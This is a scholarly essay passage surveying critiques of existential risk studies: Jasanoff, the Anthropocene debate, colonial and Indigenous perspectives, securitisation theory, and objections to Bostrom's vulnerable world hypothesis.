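Agarwal and Narain also objected to counting every tonne of emissions alike. Jasanoff explains that they wanted to separate the subsistence emissions of the poor from the luxury emissions of the rich, and to take account of the colonial history behind the difference. A rice farmer's methane and a commuter's exhaust may warm the planet equally, but it is much harder to justify asking the farmer to stop.

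The dispute supports the STS thesis well for humanity as the cause of danger. It does not make the global total wrong, because the world in the example emitted about 6,000 million tonnes of carbon under either rule, and the climate responds to that total. But the total does not determine who should cut their emissions, and WRI's formula suggested an answer in a step that was easy to overlook.

### Four questions for experts

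In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) proposed a way to bring such choices into the open. She argued that governments rely on "technologies of hubris", predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis that are supposed to provide control. People who use these methods tend to overestimate how much they have covered. They shut out citizens who cannot express an objection in technical terms, and they struggle with challenges to their assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining tests of single chemicals although people normally encounter many at once. In 1984, gas from an American-designed factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal. The chemical industry then improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

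She wanted experts to supplement prediction with "technologies of humility", which are habits of inquiry organised around four topics. She supplied a question for each: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?).

When experts frame a problem too narrowly, the solution will be narrow too. Ord's estimate of one in six is the chance that humanity will lose its long-term potential in the coming century. Researchers could instead estimate the chance that at least one people will be destroyed in that time. That chance cannot be lower than the chance of human extinction, and it may be much higher than one in six, because many disasters could destroy a people without ending humanity's long-term potential. Focusing on it might also lead to different priorities.

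Jasanoff complains that analysts of vulnerability treat people as passive objects in the path of a hazard. The analysts sort populations into groups, such as children or the most heavily exposed, but they mostly use physical and biological indicators and leave out history, place and social ties, which affect whether people recover. In a famine after a nuclear war, for instance, survival could depend on whether neighbours shared their grain, and those neighbours would know more about that than a modeller.

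She uses the example of a seed to argue for asking about distribution. In 1998 an American company patented a technique for making crops whose seed would not grow, which would have protected seed companies' patents by preventing farmers from replanting what they harvested. Official reviewers had not addressed this consequence for poor farmers. A small activist organisation raised the issue, and its campaign forced Monsanto, which was reportedly about to acquire the company, to back down. Similarly, a single probability of catastrophe does not show who profits from the activity that creates the danger.

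Learning from failure is difficult because people draw different lessons from it, and those in power often disagree with those they exclude about its causes. Since nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, existential risk researchers must rely on smaller disasters and near misses, which can also be interpreted in different ways. The false alarms of the Cold War might mean that nuclear safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky.

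Jasanoff agrees on some points with the researchers her argument challenges. She says that predictive methods draw attention to well-defined, short-term risks and away from uncertain, long-term ones, which is also a standard complaint in existential risk studies. She accepts that some dangers cut across class, as when the attack on the World Trade Center killed both executives and janitors. In a footnote she cites the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an early warning about self-replicating technologies, as one example of the worry that innovation is advancing faster than people can control it.

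She also acknowledges that greater openness can make a dispute worse, and she describes her four topics as untested starting points. She does not discuss a further limit on participation in biosecurity, where public debate about how to build a dangerous pathogen could help someone build one.

### The Anthropocene dispute

Scholars of climate change have already argued about whether to treat humanity as one subject in debates over the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity has become a major force shaping the planet. Geologists voted in 2024 against formally recognising the epoch, but the word is still widely used.

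In "The Climate of History: Four Theses" (2009), Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that climate change breaks down the old separation between natural and human history, because people now act on the planet as a geological force. Historians of modern freedom and globalisation therefore have to reconsider their subject, since people won many modern freedoms with the help of fossil fuels. His third thesis was that historians need to combine the history of capitalism with the history of the human species. His fourth was that this combination strains historical understanding, because nobody experiences being a species. Chakrabarty had made his reputation by criticising universal histories that took Europe as their model, so his use of "species" surprised many readers.

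He anticipated the complaint that "mankind" conceals the responsibility of rich countries and classes, and accepted that they bore most of it. He kept the term because the conditions human beings need to live, such as tolerable temperatures, are the same under capitalism and socialism. He saw humanity as a universal that arises from a shared sense of catastrophe, which is close to what Russell and Anders had thought about the bomb.

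In "The geology of mankind?" (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg objected that a small minority of British manufacturers had introduced the steam engine for their own profit, and that the rest of humanity had no say. Writers on the Anthropocene often began their story with the human mastery of fire. Malm and Hornborg replied that people everywhere have used fire for hundreds of thousands of years, so it cannot explain why a fossil-fuel economy arose in one country in the nineteenth century. They thought such writers had traced climate change to human action, then made it look natural again by attributing it to human nature.

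The most quoted part of the dispute is about lifeboats. Chakrabarty wrote in 2009 that the rich and privileged would have no lifeboats in the climate crisis, unlike in the crises of capitalism, and he cited drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California. Malm and Hornborg thought this was plainly wrong. Hurricane Katrina had affected black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans very differently, and rising seas threaten Bangladesh in a way they do not threaten the Netherlands. They predicted that the rich would have lifeboats for as long as human societies exist.

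Chakrabarty defended his claim in later essays. If the rich could buy their way out and only the poor suffered, he argued, the rich would have no reason to act unless the poor were strong enough to force them, which they are not. He also asked readers to imagine a fairer world with the same number of people, all of them prosperous thanks to cheap fossil fuels, and pointed out that its climate would be worse.

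Chakrabarty had the stronger case about humanity as the eventual victim, and Malm and Hornborg had the stronger one about humanity as the cause. Malm and Hornborg's examples are disasters that many people survived, and in such disasters money clearly helps. Chakrabarty's claim concerns where warming could finally lead. Their prediction doesn't cover extinction, because it applies only while human societies exist. Even in an extinction, though, the poor might die decades before the rich. Chakrabarty's imagined fairer world shows that the size of a danger is a separate matter from the justice of its causes, but it doesn't show that the species as a whole caused the warming that has occurred.

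### From the planet to a mine in Gabon

In "Interscalar Vehicles for an African Anthropocene" (2018), the historian Gabrielle Hecht proposed considering both scales together by following a single object that connects a planetary claim to a particular place, and a human lifetime to geological time. She called such objects interscalar vehicles.

Her main example is uranium-bearing rock from Gabon, a former French colony. In 1972, French scientists noticed that some Gabonese uranium contained slightly less than the normal amount of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They traced the uranium to a deposit at Oklo, where a natural nuclear reaction had run about two billion years earlier. Oklo interested engineers planning to bury nuclear waste because it offered evidence of how well rock could hold radioactive material over immense periods. The same rock passed through the mine at Mounana,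 where Gabonese workers breathed in radon and radioactive dust and the French-run company released its waste into the surrounding land and water. Hecht insists on telling the story of the rock as both a finding about deep time and a story about miners' lungs.

Hecht was writing about the Anthropocene, but her method also suits nuclear war, a standard existential risk. In an estimate of the chance that nuclear war will end civilisation, the harm lies in the future. But someone who followed the uranium from the mine to the warhead would find people already injured by weapons production.

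The method depends on choosing a good object. A researcher who followed a vial of smallpox vaccine would pass through poor villages too, but would mostly find lives saved by an effort that its organisers undertook in humanity's name. Following an interscalar vehicle can show that a connection exists, but showing how typical or important it is takes other evidence.

### When construction counts against a category

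None of this shows that "humanity at risk" is a false or useless category. Jasanoff herself lists blood pressure, the periodic table and the ozone hole among the things that scientists put together and people accept as real. She quotes the environmental historian William Cronon, who called nature a human construction but added that the non-human world is no "mere figment of our imaginations". Haraway wrote that it is "not enough" to show that every piece of knowledge has a history, because people also need better accounts of the world. Scientists constructed the ozone hole from instrument readings, and governments then made a treaty that protects people in every country.

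A critic of the unified-humanity framing therefore has to show more than that the category was constructed. She needs to identify another way of grouping or counting people that researchers could have used, and show that using it would change a conclusion that somebody acts on. She also has to explain why the alternative is better for the purpose at hand, since every category hides differences. "The Global South," for example, groups a Johannesburg mine owner with his workers. If she also claims that talk of humanity causes neglect, she needs evidence that the neglected groups would have received more attention without it.

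Agarwal and Narain met most of these demands. They proposed a different rule, showed that it reversed India's position, and argued that it was fairer. How easily a critic of existential risk studies can do the same depends on the catastrophe. If an asteroid would kill everyone, regrouping people doesn't change who dies, though it may change who ought to pay for the defence. If a pandemic or a nuclear winter would leave survivors, the choice of groups matters a great deal, because a global death toll can hide the disappearance of whole peoples.

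Jasanoff's account of how experts build global facts fits Ord's estimate of existential risk less closely than it fits climate science. Independent teams have recalculated the global mean temperature, while Ord's figure of one in six is one philosopher's considered judgement, with much less institutional machinery behind it than the climate assessments she studied. But his figure also depends far more on who makes the judgement, and almost two thirds of the published literature on existential risk comes from the United States and Britain. A critic could test whether this matters by asking researchers in Lagos, Dhaka and La Paz the same questions and seeing whether the estimates, or the list of dangers, changed.

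## Whose world ends: critiques from the history of colonialism and race

If the field of existential risk asked researchers in Lagos or La Paz for estimates, they would still need to know whose potential counts as humanity's and what counts as the end of the world. Scholars of colonialism and race think the field has gone wrong on both points. They claim that people who say "humanity" often mean one kind of human being, and that the world has already ended for some peoples.

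A critic can hold one of these claims without the other. Someone might count every living person equally but forget colonial history, or know that history well but still take a prosperous European as the model of a human life.

### Man and the human

The claim about who counts as human draws most on the work of the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) argued that a "Western bourgeois" idea of the human, which she calls Man, "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". Man is one idea of what a human being is. When people treat it as the only one, they mistake the interests of those who fit it for the interests of the species.

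In Wynter's history, the clergy of medieval western Europe defined a human being as a Christian, sinful by nature, and used that definition to place themselves above laypeople, including merchants and rulers. Renaissance humanists weakened the clergy's authority by describing human beings as rational creatures and subjects of a state, a figure Wynter calls Man1. In the nineteenth century, Europeans redefined the human in biological terms, a figure she calls Man2.

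Each definition of the human came with a contrasting group. Medieval Christians had defined themselves against heretics, infidels and Jews. Following the anthropologist Jacob Pandian, Wynter argues that Europeans later defined themselves against the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans, whom they portrayed as irrational. The sixteenth-century Spanish scholar Ginés de Sepúlveda thought that Spaniards differed from Indigenous Americans almost as men differ from monkeys. When Europeans came to define the human in biological terms, they put people of Black African descent at the bottom, as supposedly the least evolved. They used race, as earlier societies had used gods and ancestors, to make a ranking that people had chosen seem beyond human choice.

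Wynter sees benefit as well as harm in the change. When Europeans stopped explaining nature by the supernatural, they could develop the physical sciences and then biology, which she calls an emancipatory development. She objects that they achieved it through conquest and slavery.

She also makes the much larger claim that present struggles over race, class, gender, global warming and the distribution of the Earth's resources are all facets of one conflict between Man and the human species. This is difficult to test, because a history of an idea can show where it came from, but other evidence is needed to show that it still causes American imprisonment and African poverty.

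Critics of existential risk studies can use Wynter's argument to look for places where researchers describe one group's hopes as the potential of the species. Bostrom's early view that staying human forever would be a disaster is easy to criticize on these grounds, because it turns a small movement's ambition into a goal for everyone. Ord is harder to criticize because he leaves the choice of future to a long reflection, though a follower of Wynter would ask who takes part and whose idea of reasoning sets the rules.

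None of this affects the claim that extinction would kill everyone, because a pathogen would also kill the people whom Europeans had classed as less than human. Wynter still wants to treat humanity as a subject. She wants to secure the well-being of the whole species and objects to one part of it presenting itself as the whole. Her objection therefore applies to particular accounts of humanity's potential, and critics have to make the case against each account separately.

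### A catastrophe in the past

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2019), in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, recalls that in the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, some 1,000 miles to the south. They had to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar climate and ecosystem. Robin Kimmerer, who often tells this story, sees today's warming as the second time her people have been forced to adapt to a new climate.

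Whyte's 2018 essay *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* objects to stories that place the climate catastrophe entirely in the future. Under colonialism, Indigenous peoples have already endured what many non-Indigenous people dread most: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. In conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, Whyte came to compare extinction with what happens when colonisers cut a people off from a plant or animal that matters to them. That people has lost the species even though it may thrive elsewhere.

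Whyte asks readers to imagine how Anishinaabe ancestors from the early years of the United States would see the present. The Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, governed themselves by a seasonal round, in which authority moved among clans, villages, bands and other groups over the year. They expected newcomers to form ties of kinship with them. Today the ancestors would find descendants who have little power over their own environment, are poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, and are unknown to most Americans. Whyte thinks the ancestors would take this for dystopian science fiction.

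Whyte's thought experiment draws on what he calls spiralling time. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and he takes it to suggest that people live alongside their ancestors and descendants. They decide what to do partly by asking what their ancestors would think of the situation and what their descendants would be grateful for. Whyte admits that the answers are speculative and that the ancestors had many flaws. He guesses that the ancestors would notice women's loss of standing, and the lack of consent and trust between peoples, more than the missing plants and animals.

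Ord also asks what people owe to earlier generations, but he treats those generations as ancestors shared by everyone. The ancestors of some readers drove some of Whyte's ancestors from their land, so an appeal to a common inheritance leaves out what some heirs owe to others.

Whyte's claim is historically sound if "world" means a political order and a way of living, but it doesn't mean that anything equivalent to human extinction has already occurred. A defender of the unified-humanity framing can point out that past survivors rebuilt partly because other people were still alive. Whyte's own examples support this. Some Anishinaabe escaped removal by taking refuge with other Anishinaabe in Canada. The Menominee, who once moved across some 10 million acres near the Great Lakes, kept only about a fiftieth of that land. They have since run a timber business that keeps their forest diverse, restored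 sturgeon to their waters and worked to regain the federal recognition that the United States withdrew in the twentieth century.

The defender is right that after human extinction there would be nobody to offer asylum or restore a forest, and no descendants to be grateful. Whyte's idea of a conversation across generations helps explain what would be lost.

But the reply has little bearing on peoples who left no community able to rebuild. The survival of other humans did not help them, and often those humans had destroyed them. Evidence that humanity can recover is therefore no reassurance that a particular people can.

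This history also bears on whether survivors of a collapse could recover, a question existential risk researchers need to answer. Indigenous nations have had to rebuild after losing most of their land, their institutions and many of their people. Researchers who date human-made existential risk from 1945 are right that nobody before then had the means to kill everyone, but they can easily overlook these earlier cases.

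### Whose fear is it?

Some critics question what existential risk writers are trying to protect, as well as their neglect of the past. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse, and ask whose world is expected to end. They conclude that the assumptions in this writing reveal an interest in "securing white futures" rather than a general concern with the future. As an alternative, they offer the more just futures that Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour have imagined.

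The charge about motive is the hardest to establish, because a writer may leave out colonialism through ignorance and may fear nuclear war for everybody's sake. The charge about content is easier to check. *The Apocalypse from Below*, by the sociologist Joe Davidson (2024), summarises Mitchell and Chaudhury as showing that visions of climate apocalypse often express the fears of prosperous people in the Global North and sideline environmentalists in the Global South. Whyte's essay gives examples from fiction in which rationing and dependence on government help are signs of a ruined future, although they are ordinary conditions for many people.

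Films provide similar evidence. In *Earth beyond repair* (2020), Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan studied three recurring themes in American apocalyptic cinema: a great flood, a nuclear cataclysm and a population explosion. They argue that film-makers avoid blaming anyone by depicting "a universal human frailty", and that a fear of other races taking over the planet underlies the stories. But researchers choose their scenarios differently from film-makers, so showing the same bias in existential risk studies would require comparing the disasters researchers model with those they leave out.

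Syed Mustafa Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, extends this suspicion to artificial intelligence. Political theology is the study of how religious and political ideas of power shape each other. Ali starts with Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, who argued that theorists of the modern state took their main concepts from theology, so that an all-powerful God became an all-powerful lawgiver. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever can decide to suspend the law. Ali calls this position above the law the "God-spot" and suggests that AI is coming to occupy it.

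Ali explains the timing by what he calls White Crisis, the anxiety that white people feel when others challenge their dominance. He regards AI as an apocalyptic response to that anxiety. The world at stake is "The World", his name for the global hierarchy that emerged after Columbus's voyage of 1492. He takes from the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon the idea of a line that white colonisers drew between those they considered human and everyone else. He thinks AI and transhumanism are signs that this line is moving, and he fears that people will use AI to sort, control and kill those on the wrong side of it.

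Ali goes further than other critics of AI. Yarden Katz describes AI as a tool of white supremacy that also changes form as whiteness does, but Ali suggests that AI may *be* white supremacy in a new form. Dan McQuillan thinks AI is less an apocalyptic technology than a supercharged bureaucracy that adds to everyday cruelties in areas such as welfare. Ali accepts that these harms matter but thinks McQuillan misses the question of sovereignty.

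One of Ali's examples fits his theory poorly. To illustrate standing above the law, he cites the powerful states that have blocked a treaty against autonomous weapons, including the United States and China. Chinese leaders are unlikely to be acting out of white anxiety. Ali could answer that he defines whiteness partly as an unnoticed background standard, which people of any race might adopt. But if every powerful AI developer conforms to whiteness by definition, it is hard to think of evidence that would count against his theory.

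The origin of a fear also doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Whether people can keep control of a powerful AI system depends on how the system behaves and who operates it, even if some who worry about it borrowed imagery from the Book of Revelation. Ali's argument is more useful as a warning about authority. If people think of a machine as a god, they may stop asking which companies and officials are giving it orders.

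### Genocide on Bostrom's grid

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods combine the claims about humanity and time to criticize Bostrom's grid. They consider it callous to classify genocide as a local risk, and argue that doing so comes "dangerously close to rationalizing" the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that some part of humanity survived.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that classifying a disaster by scope does not rank it by moral worth. A doctor who distinguishes a fatal illness in one patient from an epidemic does not think the patient matters less, and Bostrom gave genocide the same severity as extinction. A closer comparison is the Genocide Convention of 1948, which protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones. Applying it correctly does not excuse the murder of political opponents. But the omission affects which killings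 trigger the treaty's obligations, so a definition can have serious consequences even if it does not imply that some victims matter less.

The reply therefore defends the grid better than it defends maxipok and the arithmetic behind it. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, preventing the murder of six million people is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by six chances in ten billion (6 × 10^6 ÷ 10^16 = 6 × 10^-10). Bostrom allows for other moral ends, so he need not act on that comparison. But the criticism still applies to anyone who sets priorities by this arithmetic alone, because they do rank genocide, and rank it very low.

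Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition of existential risk. Its perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, which looks like a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories in which totalitarian rulers tested changes in human nature.

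Bostrom, however, required the loss to be drastic as well as permanent, and whether it is drastic depends on how one measures potential. Destroying a small people hardly changes potential measured as total future happiness. But if potential consists of many distinct traditions, as Robert Adams's description of humanity's shared projects suggests, each destroyed people is a loss that no later population can replace. Even then, the loss from one genocide might not be drastic for humanity as a whole. Schuster and Woods give a good reason to measure potential differently, but they do not show that Bostrom contradicts himself. A regime that exterminated peoples across the world and could never be overthrown would count as an existential catastrophe on either measure.

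Bostrom had complained that a database search found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. In March 2020, Schuster and Woods ran a similar search and found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They cite the last figure as evidence that existential risk researchers ignore a large body of relevant scholarship. The figure shows that the scholarship exists, but to show that it is ignored, they would have to count how often existential risk researchers cite it. Their search also supports Bostrom's complaint, since it found about 72 times as many papers on genocide as on human extinction.

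Schuster and Woods concede that Bostrom doesn't deny historical suffering, that the dangers he lists are serious, and that a particular genocide may not immediately imperil humanity as a whole. They also acknowledge that most researchers now prefer the broader category of global catastrophic risk. These concessions don't weaken their strongest point, which is that people who study how humanity might be destroyed have much to learn from those who study how particular peoples have been destroyed.

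### A shared threat and an unequal past

Another reply to the critics draws on the history they cite. If colonialism left some peoples with less land, wealth and political power, a new global disaster may hurt them more than others. Whyte cites the Indigenous scholar Dan Wildcat, who traces Indigenous peoples' vulnerability to climate change to earlier removals, in which the United States moved them off their land and took children from their families to boarding schools. The Inuk activist Sheila Watt-Cloutier likewise describes climate change as one more rapid assault on a way of life already damaged by earlier ones.

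People who have lived through one catastrophe thus have a strong reason to want to prevent the next. A critic who dismissed nuclear war or a pandemic as a white preoccupation would neglect the people she meant to defend. The reply succeeds in this respect. It also fits Whyte's position, since he objects to how people tell the story of the climate crisis but does not deny that the crisis threatens Indigenous peoples.

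Indigenous peoples need not welcome everything others do to prevent disaster. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2022) argues that colonisers have often justified harm as a response to a crisis, real or imagined. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, American missionaries and teachers thought it acceptable to break up Indigenous families because they believed they were averting a spiritual catastrophe. Whyte thinks people now do similar things in the name of climate change.

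Suppose a government flooded an Indigenous valley to build a hydroelectric dam. The dam might slightly reduce the danger to everyone while repeating an old pattern of removing Indigenous peoples from their land. A measure of total risk would count only the reduced danger. This history therefore gives Indigenous peoples reason both to want lower global risk and to distrust anyone who offers to lower it without their consent.

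### Disputes among the critics

Some critical theorists worry about one response to the claim that the world has already ended, which is to look to survivors of colonialism for a model of how to live after a catastrophe. The international relations scholars Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, call this approach "affirmative" and find it in much decolonial, Indigenous and Black thought. They warn that it can make the present look natural. Praising people for their resilience under oppression, they argue, turns endless adaptation into a way of life and draws attention away from the oppression.

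They compare this with Marx's attitude to the working class. Marxists thought that poverty had degraded workers' lives and that the system behind it had to go, so they did not set out to preserve the culture of poor workers. Chipato and Chandler take a similar view of a world they regard as founded on hostility to Black people. They use the name "Black Horizon" for thinkers who want to dismantle that world before imagining another. One of these thinkers, David Marriott, criticises Wynter on this ground. He argues that anyone who claims to have escaped racism relies on a post-racial future that has not arrived, which compromises the escape.

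Whyte shares part of this worry. He complains that sympathetic scholars treat Indigenous peoples as remnants of the Holocene, the geological epoch before the proposed Anthropocene, and as keepers of the wisdom needed to save everyone else. Paul Havemann, for instance, wrote that about 5 percent of the world's people still live in harmony with nature as all our ancestors once did. Whyte notes that would-be allies have a poor record. In the nineteenth century, self-described friends of the Indian supported breaking up Indigenous territory into private property. He presents the Menominee forest as one achievement under continuing domination, so he hardly romanticises survival.

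Chipato and Chandler are right that a people's endurance does not justify the conditions they endured, but their alternative gives little guidance about catastrophic risk. They reject any picture of a better future until the present world has been taken apart, but people have to decide now whether to store vaccines and dismantle warheads. Oppressed people also depend on parts of the existing order, such as hospitals and food supplies, and would be among the first to suffer if these failed.

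Davidson defends apocalyptic politics only under conditions he borrows from just war theory, which requires a war to have an acceptable cause, conduct and outcome. An apocalyptic movement must likewise pursue a defensible goal and avoid claiming certainty about the future. It also needs the right cause, and here he distinguishes an apocalypse "from below", which oppressed people invoke, from one "from above", which powerful people invoke.

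Oppressed people, he argues, live in a society whose normal working depends on excluding them, so ordinary reform offers them little. By imagining the end of that society, they can understand their position better and see possibilities that it denies them. Visions of the end of the world inspired Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a Black man can eat in a hotel that had excluded him after disaster strikes New York. Powerful people, by contrast, have other options, which they hide by invoking the apocalypse. Colonisers claimed that the approaching end left them no choice but to dispossess Indigenous peoples, and some billionaires now present space colonies as the only way to save the species.

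Davidson considers two difficulties. The first is that people can be oppressed in one respect and dominant in another. The Book of Revelation, for example, attacks Roman rule with degrading images of women. Davidson answers that each movement sees only part of the truth and needs correction from others. The second is that far-right movements also claim to speak for the oppressed, as the Nazis did when they took over the language of medieval peasant revolts. Davidson replies that one must examine a group's real position in society instead of accepting its description of itself. This is sensible, but it is unlikely to persuade supporters of such movements, because they dispute that analysis of their position.

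Another problem is that the position of the people giving a warning does not determine whether it is true, or even whether it opens up new choices. By Davidson's test, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto was an apocalypse from above because its signatories were eminent, yet they invoked the end of the world to show governments an alternative to trying to win.

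## Who speaks and acts in humanity's name

Russell and his co-signatories spoke for the human species in 1955 without its authorisation. No institution can grant that authorisation, yet scientists, officials and company directors still speak for humanity. Scholars of international relations ask what listeners allow such speakers to do. A warning of extinction might persuade governments to give up weapons or to watch their citizens more closely.

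### How a danger becomes a security issue

Securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues developed in Copenhagen from the late 1980s, explains how leaders turn a problem into a matter of security. They argued that something becomes a security issue when people agree to treat it as one. Traditional security scholars had mostly assumed that some things, such as a neighbour's army, were security issues because they were objectively threatening.

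The process begins when someone with enough standing to be heard, the securitising actor, declares that something people value may not survive. Theorists call the valued thing the referent object, which in national security is usually the state. The speaker then asks for measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, detention without trial or war. An audience has to accept this, and until it does, the speaker has made only a securitising move.

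The audience that counts can be hard to identify. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, cites Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The invasion went ahead after Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. Theorists also disagree about how to recognise acceptance, and some, such as Thierry Balzacq, do not separate normal from exceptional politics.

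The theory applies whether or not a threat is real. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, but a government could securitise a real epidemic in the same way.

Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, examined referent objects (the things said to be threatened) larger than a state. Securitization theory had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because they can easily portray one another as threats, and partly because speakers who appeal to anything larger struggle to find an audience. Humanity, for example, has no equivalent of the parliament that a prime minister can address.

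### Putting humanity in the state's place

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, wanted governments to make the survival of humanity the aim of security policy. He was concerned with dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. He compared two existing approaches: national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individuals from harms such as hunger, disease and violence. He thought both had serious limitations against threats to everyone, and that national security thinking could even make those threats worse. For example, two rivals that each build more nuclear weapons to feel safer may both be following a competent national policy while increasing the danger to all.

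He therefore made humankind the referent object and kept the rest of the theory. He believed the logic of security stayed the same whatever people were trying to protect.

In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcomed his attempt to explain what security means in this field but doubted that humankind could simply replace the state as the thing to protect. They argued that naming humanity as the thing to protect helps to create it. Officials protecting humanity must decide what counts as its survival, who will report on its condition and which losses are tolerable. Once they write those decisions into laws and budgets, people with many different interests become, in practice, one subject with one interest. Hobson and Corry feared that this would homogenise people and conceal inequalities in who produces danger and who is exposed to it.

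They also distinguished threats from risks. A threat has a direct and looming cause, so it can end, as when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. A risk consists of conditions in which harm might arise later, and those conditions may never go away. A government that took exceptional measures against risks might never find a reason to stop.

Hobson and Corry also objected that using the language of security brings in habits of thought from the nation-state. Wæver had criticised colleagues who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security issues without considering how "us-and-them" thinking would affect those issues. If humanity becomes the referent object, the thing to be protected, somebody still has to define it and choose how to protect it. Hobson and Corry expected a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies to do this, and its particular interests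 to pass for everyone's. Schmitt had made a related argument in *The Concept of the Political* (1932), that a state which claims to fight for humanity can deny that its enemy belongs to it.

Hobson and Corry argue persuasively that a universal claim could go wrong, and there are examples in colonial history. But a universal claim need not lead to exceptional measures. Governments used ordinary diplomacy to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which was meant to protect everyone from ozone loss.

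### A test case: the vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is a good test of these fears because it openly discusses extreme measures. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued invention will eventually produce such a technology, which will very probably devastate civilisation unless people become far better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

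One of his scenarios is "easy nukes", in which anyone could build a city-destroying bomb in an ordinary kitchen. If one person in a million wanted to do so, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of punishment would not deter those willing to die, so the police would have to stop them beforehand, which would mean knowing what went on in every kitchen.

Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, artificial intelligence would help monitor the recordings, and officers could send drones or police. Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that he thought such a system might have to be in place before anyone made a dangerous invention.

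In securitisation theory, the referent object here is civilisation, and the threat is an unknown invention in the hands of unknown people. Anyone might be one of these people, so the system has to treat everyone as a suspect. The system also has no natural end, because there may always be another dangerous invention to discover. This closely fits Hobson and Corry's distinction between threats and risks. They cite the paper as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical talk of security may lead.

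Bostrom's argument, however, is conditional on the existence of a black ball, which he does not claim to know. He also acknowledges that better tools of social control could help despots stay in power. Cremer and Kemp leave out the condition when they call surveillance and preventive policing his preferred solution. They consider the defence that he was only speculating, but answer that he published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications and promoted the idea in a talk that more than 2.5 million people had viewed.

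Cremer and Kemp have three objections to the measures themselves. First, there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Second, the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that would run such a system are often the ones creating the dangers. Third, governments could instead stop developing some technologies, an option that Bostrom considers hardly realistic. Their example is weather modification, which the United States tried in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. Research seems to have declined after a 1976 convention banned its hostile use.

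The example supports bans on technologies that take large programmes to build, because inspectors can find those programmes. It gives little support to a ban on the kitchen bomb, which a government could enforce only by watching people's kitchens. Bostrom is right that a sufficiently cheap and deadly weapon would force a terrible choice, but that does not justify building the surveillance system before there is good evidence that such a weapon is possible.

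### Democratising risk

More broadly, Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future). People who hold all three believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this.

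Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to fit. This lets them discuss a shared outlook, but it also makes it easy to blame one writer for another's views. Ord, for instance, offers several reasons to care about extinction that do not require total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp reply that he still writes about space expansion admiringly and at length when he describes humanity's potential.

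They think these values are unrepresentative. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90 percent were men. They also note that Bostrom's original definition counts both extinction in a nuclear war next year and a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They expect many people to find this wrong.

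The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, a survey of transhumanists shows who joins their association, but not how many other people would agree with them. An unusual view may also be correct, but Cremer and Kemp's argument does not require it to be false. Existential risk researchers now advise governments, and a UN Secretary-General's report and a British prime minister have referred to their ideas. Letting a small group with similar values guide decisions for everyone is itself a gamble when nobody knows which moral view is right.

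One way to lose that gamble is through response risk, the danger people create when they try to reduce another danger. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen their own authority. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments that invoked more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that the powers may do harm, but governments that cope badly may both need more powers and lose more lives.

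Their main historical case is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes. The threat also served to justify unprecedented secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

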